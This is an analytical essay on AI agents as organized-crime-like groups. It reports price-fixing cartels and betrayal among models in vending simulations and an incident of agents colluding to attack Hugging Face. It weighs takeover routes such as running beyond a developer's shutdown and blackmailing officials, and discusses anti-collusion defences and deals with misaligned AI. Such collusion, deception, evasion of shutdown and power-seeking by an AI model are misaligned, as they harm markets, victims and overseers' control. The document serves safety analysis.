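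### Cartels among vending machines

Agents that can send messages have made explicit deals. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which each model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked". By June, the newer Claude Fable 5 was forming price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

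A game in July included both a betrayal and an informer. The players, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

Made-up sales figures illustrate the temptation to cheat. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50. If one machine cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 90 and earns $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others match its price the next day, all three earn $19.20, so the machine that cheated loses only 30 cents a day from then on. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if the others respond much more harshly. A price war at $1.60 would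 leave each machine with $3 a day and erase the gain from cheating within three days.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to management, because it considered the price cut competitive rather than fraudulent. After Opus matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus be fined or disqualified. Management acknowledged such reports but never acted on them.

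Sol's complaint shows that an AI agent may inform on a partner to gain an advantage, as some criminals do. It also shows why a cartel needs a credible judge. The Commission could enforce its rulings with violence, while the agents running the vending machines had only a manager who never intervened. TechFeed reported that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. One game isn't enough to tell whether Sol finished first because of the betrayal.

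Closely related models also differ greatly in how readily they form cartels. Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, although it still lied to suppliers. There were few games and the opponents differed, but the contrast fits the idea that copies of a model share a tendency, so a thousand copies might all be willing to collude or all refuse, depending on the model.

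### Groups that work for one goal

Cartel members are rivals, but companies also build teams of AI agents that work for a single client. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with a single agent running the same model on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on conduct that American regulators had alleged was illegal, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects. One was a news recommendation system, which could gain views by recommending misinformation. The other was a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat, which could cut costs at the risk of missing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the consulting projects, the agents had roles such as manager, specialist and intern, and worked together by email.

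The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, a single agent's consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. An AI model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing their origin also found a gap. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way.

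Part of the explanation is that each agent worked on a narrow piece of the problem and lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole. A gang that keeps its crews apart does this on purpose, but here it resulted from an ordinary division of labour. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. A gang could not safely do the same, because a member who refused might go to the police. The teams in the experiment did not face that risk, so they lost only one worker when an agent refused.

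AI agents can also create rules without being told to. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the video game Minecraft trying to build a thriving civilization. When food ran short, they set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and appointed agents to run things. Ada, the agent listed first in their directory, became the leader in practice. These are some of the institutions that Leeson and Skarbek found among pirates. But the agents shared a goal, and there was no outsider they could betray one another to, so the game tested their ability to organize more than their loyalty.

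In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents cooperated without permission during a test at OpenAI, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the investigators found no evidence that any of the agents tried to warn a human. The agents were trying to pass the test, not to gain lasting power.

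If each agent had been able to warn someone and had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability that none would was about 6 in a million. Either agents were much less likely than that to inform, or their decisions were closely connected. The test also made it easy to stay loyal, because one agent could pass without taking anything from another. Agents that had seized money or accounts would have to divide them, and Sol broke its agreement for a one-cent advantage.

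## Whether capture alone could give an AI lasting control

A gang whose members stay loyal can collect from the same streets for decades and still never run the country. An AI that lived by capture might also stop there. The argument that it could go further combines claims by economists, historians and AI researchers, and has five steps:

1. What people already own and control far exceeds what a new AI could soon produce.
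2. AI makes it cheaper to extort victims, infiltrate enforcement and divide opponents.
3. Captured money and offices help to capture more.
4. Defenders respond too slowly to stop this growth.
5. An AI could therefore gain lasting control without ever producing more than humanity does.

### Wealth that shrinks when someone seizes it

Suppose an economy has $100 trillion in assets. An AI that started with $10 million and doubled its wealth every year through honest work would need about 17 years to own 1% of them. An AI that captured existing assets could reach the same 1% without waiting for new ones to be built.

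Much wealth loses its value when someone seizes it. Suppose a software company is worth $100 million, of which $20 million is cash and equipment. The other $80 million is what investors would pay for its future profits, which depend on staff staying and customers trusting the company. A thief who took over openly would lose most of that $80 million. Courts decide who owns land and shares, and banks can freeze stolen money.

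An AI that captured an office would also depend on other authorities to carry out its decisions. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, uses the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a decision. If an AI used a minister's account to order a payment of $50 million, the order would work only if the treasury and the bank honoured it.

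An AI that leaves its host in place loses much less of the value it captures. If the AI secretly steered the software company's contracts, the staff would keep working and the customers would keep paying. Capture could also outpace production despite heavy losses. If an AI took $100 billion in assets and lost 90% of their value, it would still have $10 billion, which the honest AI would need ten years to accumulate. There is plenty to take, so the harder question is whether an AI could take that much before someone stopped it.

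### Cheaper attacks and weak hosts

There is fairly good evidence that AI makes individual tasks involved in capture easier. Chatbots have out-argued champion debaters, and a criminal has used a coding agent for extortion. But AI also makes defence easier, and in Hirshleifer's contest model, equal improvements on both sides cancelled out.

The improvements may not be equal for every host. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts a company like Google, which could strengthen its defences, with schools, hospitals and water systems, which can take years to fix their software. Most of these weaker hosts control little beyond their own budgets, so an AI could take over many of them without coming close to running a government. Suppliers of widely used software are an exception. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm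 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. But the update gave nobody control of these organisations, and an AI that disabled a hospital would gain nothing unless somebody paid it to stop.

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects AI to find loopholes in tax codes, financial regulations and political rules, much as it finds flaws in software. This form of capture needs no break-in. A person might ask for it, or an AI might do it unintentionally while pursuing another goal. Schneier considers the second case more dangerous because people might not notice it. Exploiting a loophole costs less than bribing an official, and it may be legal. But as with a price cartel, the money would normally go to the AI's user.

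### Whether capture feeds on itself

Suppose an AI doubles what it controls in each round of capture. Ten rounds would multiply its holdings by about a thousand, but in each round someone might expose the AI and shut it down. The table shows how the AI's chances of avoiding this depend on how the risk changes as its holdings grow.

| Risk of exposure in each round | Chance of surviving ten rounds |
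|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 11% |
| Starts at 20% and halves every round | 65% |
| Starts at 5% and rises by 5 percentage points every round | 3% |

A taker might lower its risk by using its gains to weaken enforcement. But one whose growth alarmed people would face rising risk and would probably fail, even if it started out much safer than the first. The third step of the argument therefore holds only if captured resources protect the taker more than the attention they attract endangers it. Among human takers, some princes have managed this on the scale of a whole country, but mafias mostly have not.

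### Why mafias rarely replace states

Exposure is one reason, since a larger group has more members who can inform on it, as Reuter's work on illegal firms suggests. A group that openly challenged the government would invite a response from the army as well as the police.

Mafias also depend on the state they live off. The state collects the taxes that pay for rigged contracts, and its courts protect the legal businesses that mafiosi buy with their profits. A mafia that skims $10 million from a $100 million road contract would gain little by taking over the ministry, because it would then have to raise the $100 million itself.

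Most criminal groups don't want to govern a country. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing (2022) writes that criminal groups, unlike rebels, don't aim to topple a state or break away from it, and that their rule is embedded in the state's. *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020) estimates that tens if not hundreds of millions of people live under some form of criminal rule, in places that states can generally enter at will. The pattern has exceptions because, as the think tank ODI points out, the line between criminal and political groups is often blurred.

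In Medellín, Colombia, one of the best-documented cases, gangs settle disputes and provide security even though the city has a working government. *Gang Rule* draws on interviews with leaders from 30 criminal groups and a field experiment on how gangs respond to the state. The leaders said they governed to protect their drug income from the police. The police have fewer reasons to enter an orderly neighbourhood, and residents who value the gang's services are less likely to help the police. Lessing, Blattman and colleagues therefore argue that a stronger state presence can give gangs more reason to govern.

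An AI whose only goal was to protect some other activity might likewise start to settle disputes or hand out favours. But it might stop there, as Medellín's gangs have, once it judged itself safe enough.

### How princes built states

Tilly argues that European states grew out of something close to protection rackets. A lord who defeated his neighbours needed men, food and money for the next war, and took them from the people he controlled. Taking them regularly required tax collectors, police and courts, as well as disarming local nobles who could have claimed the same resources. In an example Tilly bases on Frederic Lane's work, a prince who spends 50 million pounds on armed force and collects 75 million in taxes keeps 25 million, which he can spend on further conquests.

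These gains tended to last. Taxes that rose during a war rarely fell back to their old level, and in Britain they rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Rulers also gave powerful nobles tax exemptions, honorary offices and claims on the treasury, so that the nobles would lose if the ruler fell. Tilly stresses that the rulers wanted to defeat their rivals and created national states only as a by-product. An AI could similarly end up in control by removing one threat after another without planning to rule.

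Tilly's essay is a sketch, and he admits that it offers "no evidence worthy of the name". The process he describes was also slow. Cardinal Richelieu began to disarm France's great lords in the 1620s, and the royal monopoly of force took another half-century to become effective. Early princes had many rivals, but few princes faced anything like a modern police force and army on their own territory, as a mafia does from the start and an AI would too.

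When ordinary people resisted strongly, princes who needed their taxes and service conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. Tilly's history supports the idea that capture can grow into lasting rule, but the rulers who succeeded became partly producers, because they supplied protection and law.

An AI might avoid this bargain with the population if its strength came from elsewhere. Tilly observed that many newer states got weapons and military training from foreign powers, and that their armies faced fewer constraints because those states had not had to bargain with their populations. An AI with its own income and rented computers in another country would be just as free of the need for consent from the people it controlled.

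### Which limits would bind an AI

Gangs lose leaders to old age and prison and have to find and train replacements. Software doesn't age, and a copy of an AI needs no further training. But developers regularly replace their models, so to last, an AI would have to run somewhere its developer couldn't shut it down.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI could arrange to run on a cloud company's computers, either by paying or by hiding its use from whoever did pay. Nobody could then switch it off, he said. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replied that such fears are unrealistic for now, because the smartest models need massive data centres and few places could host them.

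Computing also costs money. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, calls this a "leash" that ordinary botnets never had. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that costs its operator little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computers to run it. If each copy cost $2 an hour, 1,000 copies would have to take in about $17.5 million a year to keep running. They could steal the computing time instead, but it would then appear on somebody else's bill. Cost is less of a constraint for weaker models that anyone can download, which some criminals already use when commercial models block them.

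Trust may be less of a problem for AI agents than for gangsters, at least when the agents are copies of one model with a shared goal. It is less clear whether AI agents would be easier to detect. An agent has no face or fingerprints and can work through thousands of accounts, but computers record much of what it does, and companies that sell access to models can monitor their use.

An AI's lack of physical force is probably the tightest limit on its control. A mafia backs most of its threats with violence, but an AI would have to hire violent people or capture an organization that already employs them. As long as the police can enter the building where an AI runs, it is as vulnerable as a gang whose neighbourhood they can enter at will. It might keep them out by blackmailing the officials who would order a raid, or by becoming so useful that those officials were reluctant to order one. Either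 way, its control would last only as long as the officials went along with it.

### How fast defenders respond

If an AI doubled what it controlled every month through capture, its holdings would be less than a fifth larger if defenders reacted within a week of first noticing it, but about 4,000 times as large if they took a year.

Political institutions are among the slower to respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In the time it can take to pass a major law, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the largest AI companies. But many responses need no new law. A bank can freeze an account within hours, and an AI company can cut off a customer. The delay matters most when defenders lack the legal power to act or don't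 know that anything is wrong.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm with similar misalignment but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months, and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check the forecast.

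Several security experts doubted that AI could take over completely. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that this would be nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Sabin adds that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off. Others thought the danger was real, including Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, who said that agents could already cause billions in damage by compromising a few software providers that many companies rely on.

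Dhamani's question matters most here, because causing damage is different from gaining control. A botnet that caused $300 billion in damage would not own $300 billion. It would still have to use its access to extract payments or obedience, which would take all the work of running a racket. Even if Amodei's forecast came true, it would show that defenders were slow, but not that the swarm could keep what it had taken.

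### Whether an AI would try

Reports of such incidents often say that AI agents have "gone rogue". Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that the phrase means acting beyond the assigned task. Critics think the phrase misdescribes what happened. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do, in test environments with very lax security. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism but treats the incidents as serious.

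The critics have a good point about motives, but a system that takes over accounts to finish a task has still taken them over. Their criticism counts more against lasting control than against the claim that capture happened, because an agent that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to keep the accounts afterwards.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a framework for working out when seeking power would pay. The AI must be able to make and carry out long plans. It must also care about results far enough ahead for power to help, so an agent that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a takeover that lasts years. Finally, the attempt must be better than its best harmless alternative. One way to write this last condition is

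*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *C* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* and *F* are the values of success and failure, *C* is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and *B* is the value of the harmless alternative. Suppose *V* is 100, *B* is 50, *C* is 10 and *F* is 0. The AI tries only if its chance of success is above 60%. If *F* is instead −100, making failure as bad as success is good, the chance must be above 80%.

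Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed, by any of many routes, so the other factors in its decision hardly matter. Those factors are much more important for an AI that could succeed only by deceiving people or breaking into computers, and even imprecise training against those acts might deter it. But an AI might never face one big decision. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with an AI seeking a little more freedom or a few more resources, and each small step might have a good chance of success.

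David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, from June 2026, questions whether AI systems would seek that much power. He accepts that power would help many agents reach their goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

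Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which researchers have used to argue that most goals favour staying switched on. In a simplified version, an agent has three possible outcomes. One is being switched off, and the other two require staying on. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying on. Thorstad responds by replacing the single switched-off state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If there were ten of these, the best of the twelve outcomes would be harmless in ten out of every twelve assignments. He argues that either developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting outcomes is little help in predicting what an agent will do. He thinks the second is true, because training doesn't assign values at random.

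Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But in Anthropic's blackmail tests, many models recognized the ethical problem and sent the threat anyway, though they weren't seeking permanent control. The five-step argument is therefore more about what an AI could do than what it would do. Someone could supply the missing motive by building an AI to seek power.

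### Capture at middling capability

Capture may matter most for an AI of middling ability. Defenders would catch a weak AI, and a very strong one could take what it wanted directly or make it without human help. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales calls this middle range a "Goldilocks zone". An AI in this zone can gain power over people and still has a reason to, because it benefits from their work or fears what they might do. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through the zone.

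Bales also considers whether the zone might not exist, because any AI able to overpower people might have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. This argument would be more convincing if AI abilities all improved together. Present systems are much better at tasks a computer can check, such as breaking into software, than at ordinary office work. An AI could therefore learn to take over a company well before it could run one, and would then need the staff to stay.

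An AI that needs people won't necessarily resort to capture. Bales points out that countries often gain more from trade than from war, since even the winner of a war suffers heavy losses. People attacked by one AI could fight back with other AIs they still controlled, so a moderately capable AI might do better to earn money and buy what it needed. Much also depends on the AI's goals. An AI that has to give one piece of stock advice in the next minute needs few resources, while one that wants as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop such open-ended goals, and he regards existing arguments for a radical takeover as speculative.

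The zone would also have to last long enough for capture to produce secure control. If capture took three years and AI passed through the zone in one, a stronger system would overtake the parasite before it had finished. Slower AI progress would give defenders more time to prepare and a parasite more time to entrench itself.

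## Defences that break up the group and its money

Defenders with enough time could borrow methods that states use against mafias. Prosecutors charge the whole organization at once, seize its money, and reward members who inform on it. Each method relies on traits of gangsters, such as their fear of prison, that AI agents may not share.

### Informers in Italy

For decades Italian prosecutors struggled to find anyone who would testify against the mafia. In 1969 they tried 64 men from the Sicilian town of Corleone over a mafia war with more than fifty murders, and the court acquitted them all. In the 1980s Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso, explained how Cosa Nostra worked to the judge Giovanni Falcone, and later received a new identity in the United States. Few followed his example until 1991, when Italy introduced leniency, meaning reduced punishment or a reward for a member who informs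 on the group. The new law cut the sentences of mafiosi who helped prosecutors and raised them for the rest, and a separate law gave informers protection. More than a thousand have since cooperated.

*Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) models how a gangster decides whether to inform. In a simplified version, a gangster who stays silent has a 60% chance of being convicted and sentenced to ten years, and he fears the gang's revenge for informing as much as four years in prison.

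| Offer and circumstances | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of informing |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sentence waived | 6 years | 9 years |
| Nine-tenths waived | 6 years | 5 years |
| Nine-tenths waived, but courts convict only 40% | 4 years | 5 years |
| Whole sentence waived, but informing costs him as much as 7 years | 6 years | 7 years |

He informs only in the second case. The third case fits the Italian data from 2000 to 2007, when fewer mafiosi cooperated in districts where courts acquitted more of them. The fourth resembles the 'Ndrangheta, whose members would be betraying their own relatives if they informed. They made up only 95 of the 833 informers in the protection programme in 2008. Leniency also has a drawback, because a recruit who expects a lighter punishment will join for less money.

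Acconcia and colleagues tested whether the law reduced crime by counting murders, since police learn of almost all of them. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991 and fell to 119 by 2007. The four provinces with the most mafia killings followed much the same path, so the end of one gang war is unlikely to explain the fall. Bank robberies, by contrast, kept rising in the 1990s. In the south, the ratio of prosecutions to cases police reported also grew about four times as fast for mafia association as for ordinary criminal association.

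The timing is consistent with the law having reduced killings, but there are other possible explanations. Prosecutors may have pushed for leniency just when many mafiosi were ready to defect. In 1992 Cosa Nostra murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino, and the state responded with a crackdown that could have reduced killings on its own. The journal version of the study, *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (2014), says only that the programme "appears to have strengthened deterrence".

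### What to offer an AI informer

Leniency depends on the offender fearing punishment, wanting the reward and believing the offer. An AI agent may not fear prison or death, so defenders would have to find something else that changes its behaviour.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme to deter collusion in which each robot in a group pays an honesty deposit. If one of five robots reports the other four for colluding and the manager confirms the report, the informer receives their deposits. With deposits of $100, it would gain $400 at no cost to the manager, but it would lose its own $100 if the report were false. To the other robots, the informer appears to be punished too, so they can't tell which of them informed. This secrecy gives the informer some protection from retaliation. But the deposit deters an agent only if losing money affects what it does.

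Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned AI systems that are too weak to take over on their own. Such a system should expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one, which may have different goals. It might therefore accept payment for revealing its own misalignment, pointing out security flaws or disclosing the signals it uses to collude with other copies. Because an AI can't sign a contract, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The trustees would hold most of it until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

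The payment needed to dissuade an AI from seizing power depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose it has a 4% chance of seizing 10,000 units of resources and gets nothing if it fails. An AI that values every unit equally would want at least 400 units to give up the attempt. If it instead values resources by their square root, the attempt is worth 0.04 × √10,000 = 4, the same as a guaranteed payment of 16 units. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends that developers try to train AI systems to avoid risk, so that people could often afford to pay them not to rebel.

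There is little evidence that payment works. Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, began with a simple tournament in which AI systems could earn a bounty. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters, and offered up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and they paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to Fish did, so the chance to be heard may have mattered more than the payment.

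Rewards can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer notes that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that members of a group could take turns colluding and informing, and that agents could make false reports against competitors. A human informer can hand over letters or account books, but an AI agent might offer only a summary or a probability, which is harder to check.

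### Whether an AI would believe the offer

Buscetta could see that he was talking to a real judge, but an AI agent often can't be sure of this, because developers control what it sees and routinely test it in invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* supports a proposal that AI companies state publicly when they intend to be honest with their systems. Such a policy would limit some safety tests, because many of them depend on deceiving the AI.

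*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about AI systems that do AI research inside a company. These systems would need accurate knowledge of the field to do their work, including how hard it is to plant false beliefs in an AI, so they could judge whether faking the evidence for a deal would take more resources than honouring it. But the argument fails if deception is easy, and researchers can already implant plausible false beliefs with moderate effort.

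Even an AI that believed the offer might doubt that it could keep the money, because it has no secure right to property and future managers could take back the payment. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests quick, irreversible payments for evidence that people can check at once. It also suggests telling honest AI systems to negotiate as if they were misaligned, so that an AI doesn't reveal misalignment merely by discussing terms.

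Confessing could still leave an AI worse off. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that an AI that exposes itself risks having its developers change it or keep it out of use. A gangster who informs usually fears revenge from his former partners, but an AI might have more to fear from the people who made the offer.

### When the partners think alike

Leniency works best when it gives each member of a cartel a reason to confess before the others do. In a European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other companies paid €2.93 billion between them.

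Copies of one AI model may not race to inform on each other. Suppose two agents each gain $10,000 if both keep quiet. If only one informs, it receives $15,000 and its partner loses $20,000. If both inform, the first receives the $15,000 and the second loses the $20,000. Each has an even chance of being first, so each loses $2,500 on average. An agent that treats its partner's decision as fixed does better by informing, whatever the partner does. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice keeps quiet, because it expects to gain $10,000 if both keep quiet and lose $2,500 on average if both inform.

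Some models do reason this way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which models played simple games after being told how similar they were to their partners. As the stated similarity rose, the models' written reasoning more often used superrationality, the idea that similar players will reach the same decision and should therefore choose what is best if both do it. This reasoning appeared in up to 96% of cases. Some models, including GPT models, tended to treat the partner as a separate decision-maker and usually expected it to defect. Because the games were simple and researchers announced the similarity, the results show more about how copies might reason than about how they would behave in a real conspiracy.

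Using different models doesn't remove the problem in principle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that can read each other's code and play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this link, so it can prove that they cooperate. Current AI agents don't make decisions by proving theorems about one another, so this is a distant concern.

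Defenders could pay every informer more than it would gain from silence, however many informed. In the example, that would cost more than $10,000 per agent, or $12 million for a group of 1,200. It is cheaper to use watchers that never belonged to the group. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes agents whose only task is to detect collusion, preferably alongside models with different designs and training. Developers can also put an offer to thousands of copies of an AI in different words, which a prosecutor cannot do with a gang member. However, each insincere offer would make the next one less believable.

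Leniency therefore has to be adapted for AI agents. It can't rely on fear of prison or a race to confess, and an offer needs quick payment and evidence that people can check. In work published in 2025 and 2026, such deals were only proposed or tested in small experiments.

### Charging the whole organization

An informer is more valuable when prosecutors can use his testimony against the whole group. In 1982 Italy made it a crime to belong to a mafia, defined by its use of intimidation and the resulting silence. Buscetta's testimony then helped Falcone argue that Cosa Nostra was a single hierarchy whose leaders were responsible for crimes committed for its benefit. In December 1987 the court in Palermo convicted 360 of the 474 defendants. Acconcia and colleagues count 5,443 convictions under the 1982 law by 2001.

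The American equivalent is the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970. It punishes people who run or take part in an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering, which means at least two crimes from a long list within ten years. The enterprise can be a company, a union or an informal group. Prosecutors can therefore combine crimes that different members committed years apart into one case. In 1986 they used RICO against the Commission that settled disputes between the New York families, and a jury convicted eight men. Three of them, whom prosecutors identified as heads of families, each received a sentence of 100 years.

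RICO may have been only one of several causes of the American mafia's decline, but the reasoning behind the law is sound. If prosecutors jail one member, the others can recruit a replacement and carry on.

In an experiment with three models, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that AI agents can do something similar. Pairs of agents checked each other's work and earned rewards that favoured approving it. The rules required each agent to read its partner's complete records before approving the work, but the records were too long to send. Once a pair had started breaking this rule together, Cahyono saved its history and continued from it under different conditions.

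| Change to the pair | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that rewards had stopped: rounds in which both broke the rule | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, no reward: approvals by the remaining agent | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward: rounds in which both broke the rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The replacement agents never approved unverified work when there was no reward, but when rewards continued, they often picked up the old habit. Gemini pairs with one experienced colluder colluded within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Fines had no significant effect unless a message explained the violation, and even then they worked well on only one model. Allowing agents to send complete records worked best, because they could then do the job properly. The former colluders then wrongly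 approved only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work.

Approving a colleague's work under an impossible rule is a mild offence that many office workers would commit. But the experiment suggests that removing one agent may achieve little. It also suggests a remedy, since the operator can erase every member's memory, which no court can do to a gang.

### Who the enterprise is

A RICO charge requires a person or company as the defendant. Suppose 40 agents, built on models from three developers and working for 25 firms, begin diverting payments to one another. As in Krook's scenarios, the agents can't be defendants. The firms may have known nothing, and the developers may be competitors who never agreed to anything, so there may be nobody to convict despite a pattern of racketeering.

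Proving that the agents formed a group would also be difficult. Two gangsters who commit the same unusual crime on the same night have probably talked to each other, but two copies of a model might act alike only because they had the same training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* calls distinguishing coordination from such coincidence the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents. A developer could also slightly alter a banned model and release it under a new name, and there is no agreed standard for when an altered model becomes a different one.

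Registering AI agents would help with part of this problem. Hadfield and Koh compare it to the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed in China, which made people easier to tax, and to the registration that lets companies sue and be sued. They wrote in December 2025 that AI agents had no such system, and they considered two ways to create one.

One proposal would require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is liable for everything it does. Victims would then know whom to sue. However, the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" will not foresee much of what it does. Lawmakers would have to write new rules, which might discourage people from using agents at all.

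Under the second, the agent would become a legal person, like a corporation, and own assets that a court could seize. This deters an agent only if it has enough to lose. An agent with $5,000 that causes a loss of $1 million leaves its victims $995,000 short, so the law would also have to require insurance or a large deposit. Legal ownership would also give a parasitic AI a safer place to keep its gains. Registering the agent to a human owner seems the better choice for this purpose, because the owner can't avoid a judgment by starting a new copy of the agent.

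Neither system works if agents can erase or falsify their records, a possibility that Hadfield and Koh also raise. An agent that steals computing power to run copies of itself has no reason to register them. But registration would make unregistered copies easier to notice, just as a car without number plates stands out when other cars have them.

RICO and similar laws therefore fail against a group of agents with no guilty person behind it, although prosecutors can still use them against people who knowingly run a group of agents. The companies that host the agents can act more easily, because they can restrict, suspend or permanently ban a whole group without proving a crime. Their difficulty is deciding how much to switch off. If 1,200 of a million copies colluded, suspending the whole model would stop 998,800 others from working, and customers would object. Small thefts might therefore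 go unpunished, as in Thompson's model.

### Following the money

A crime boss who keeps his money can pay lawyers, officials and the families of jailed members even from prison, so states try to find and confiscate that money. Banks must identify their customers, and governments can order them to block payments or freeze accounts. The trial of the Casalesi clan, part of the Camorra of Naples, ended in 2008 with all 36 defendants convicted, and the authorities confiscated nearly €6 billion. Such figures show that states can reach criminal wealth, but they don't measure how much crime confiscation prevents.

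The method assumes that the offender needs money and that the money passes through someone who will obey a court. An AI agent that demands access or protection from shutdown may never handle money, but one that has to pay for its own computing may depend on it as much as a mafia does.

When an agent uses an ordinary bank account, existing controls work without much change. The bank knows whose account it is, can freeze it, and can often reverse a mistaken payment. The owner can cap what the agent spends and limit whom it pays. These caps have to cover groups of agents as well, because 1,000 agents that can each spend $500 a day can together send one recipient $500,000 without breaking any individual limit. The bank would need to add up payments by owner and by recipient, which is another reason to link every agent to an identifiable person.

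### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

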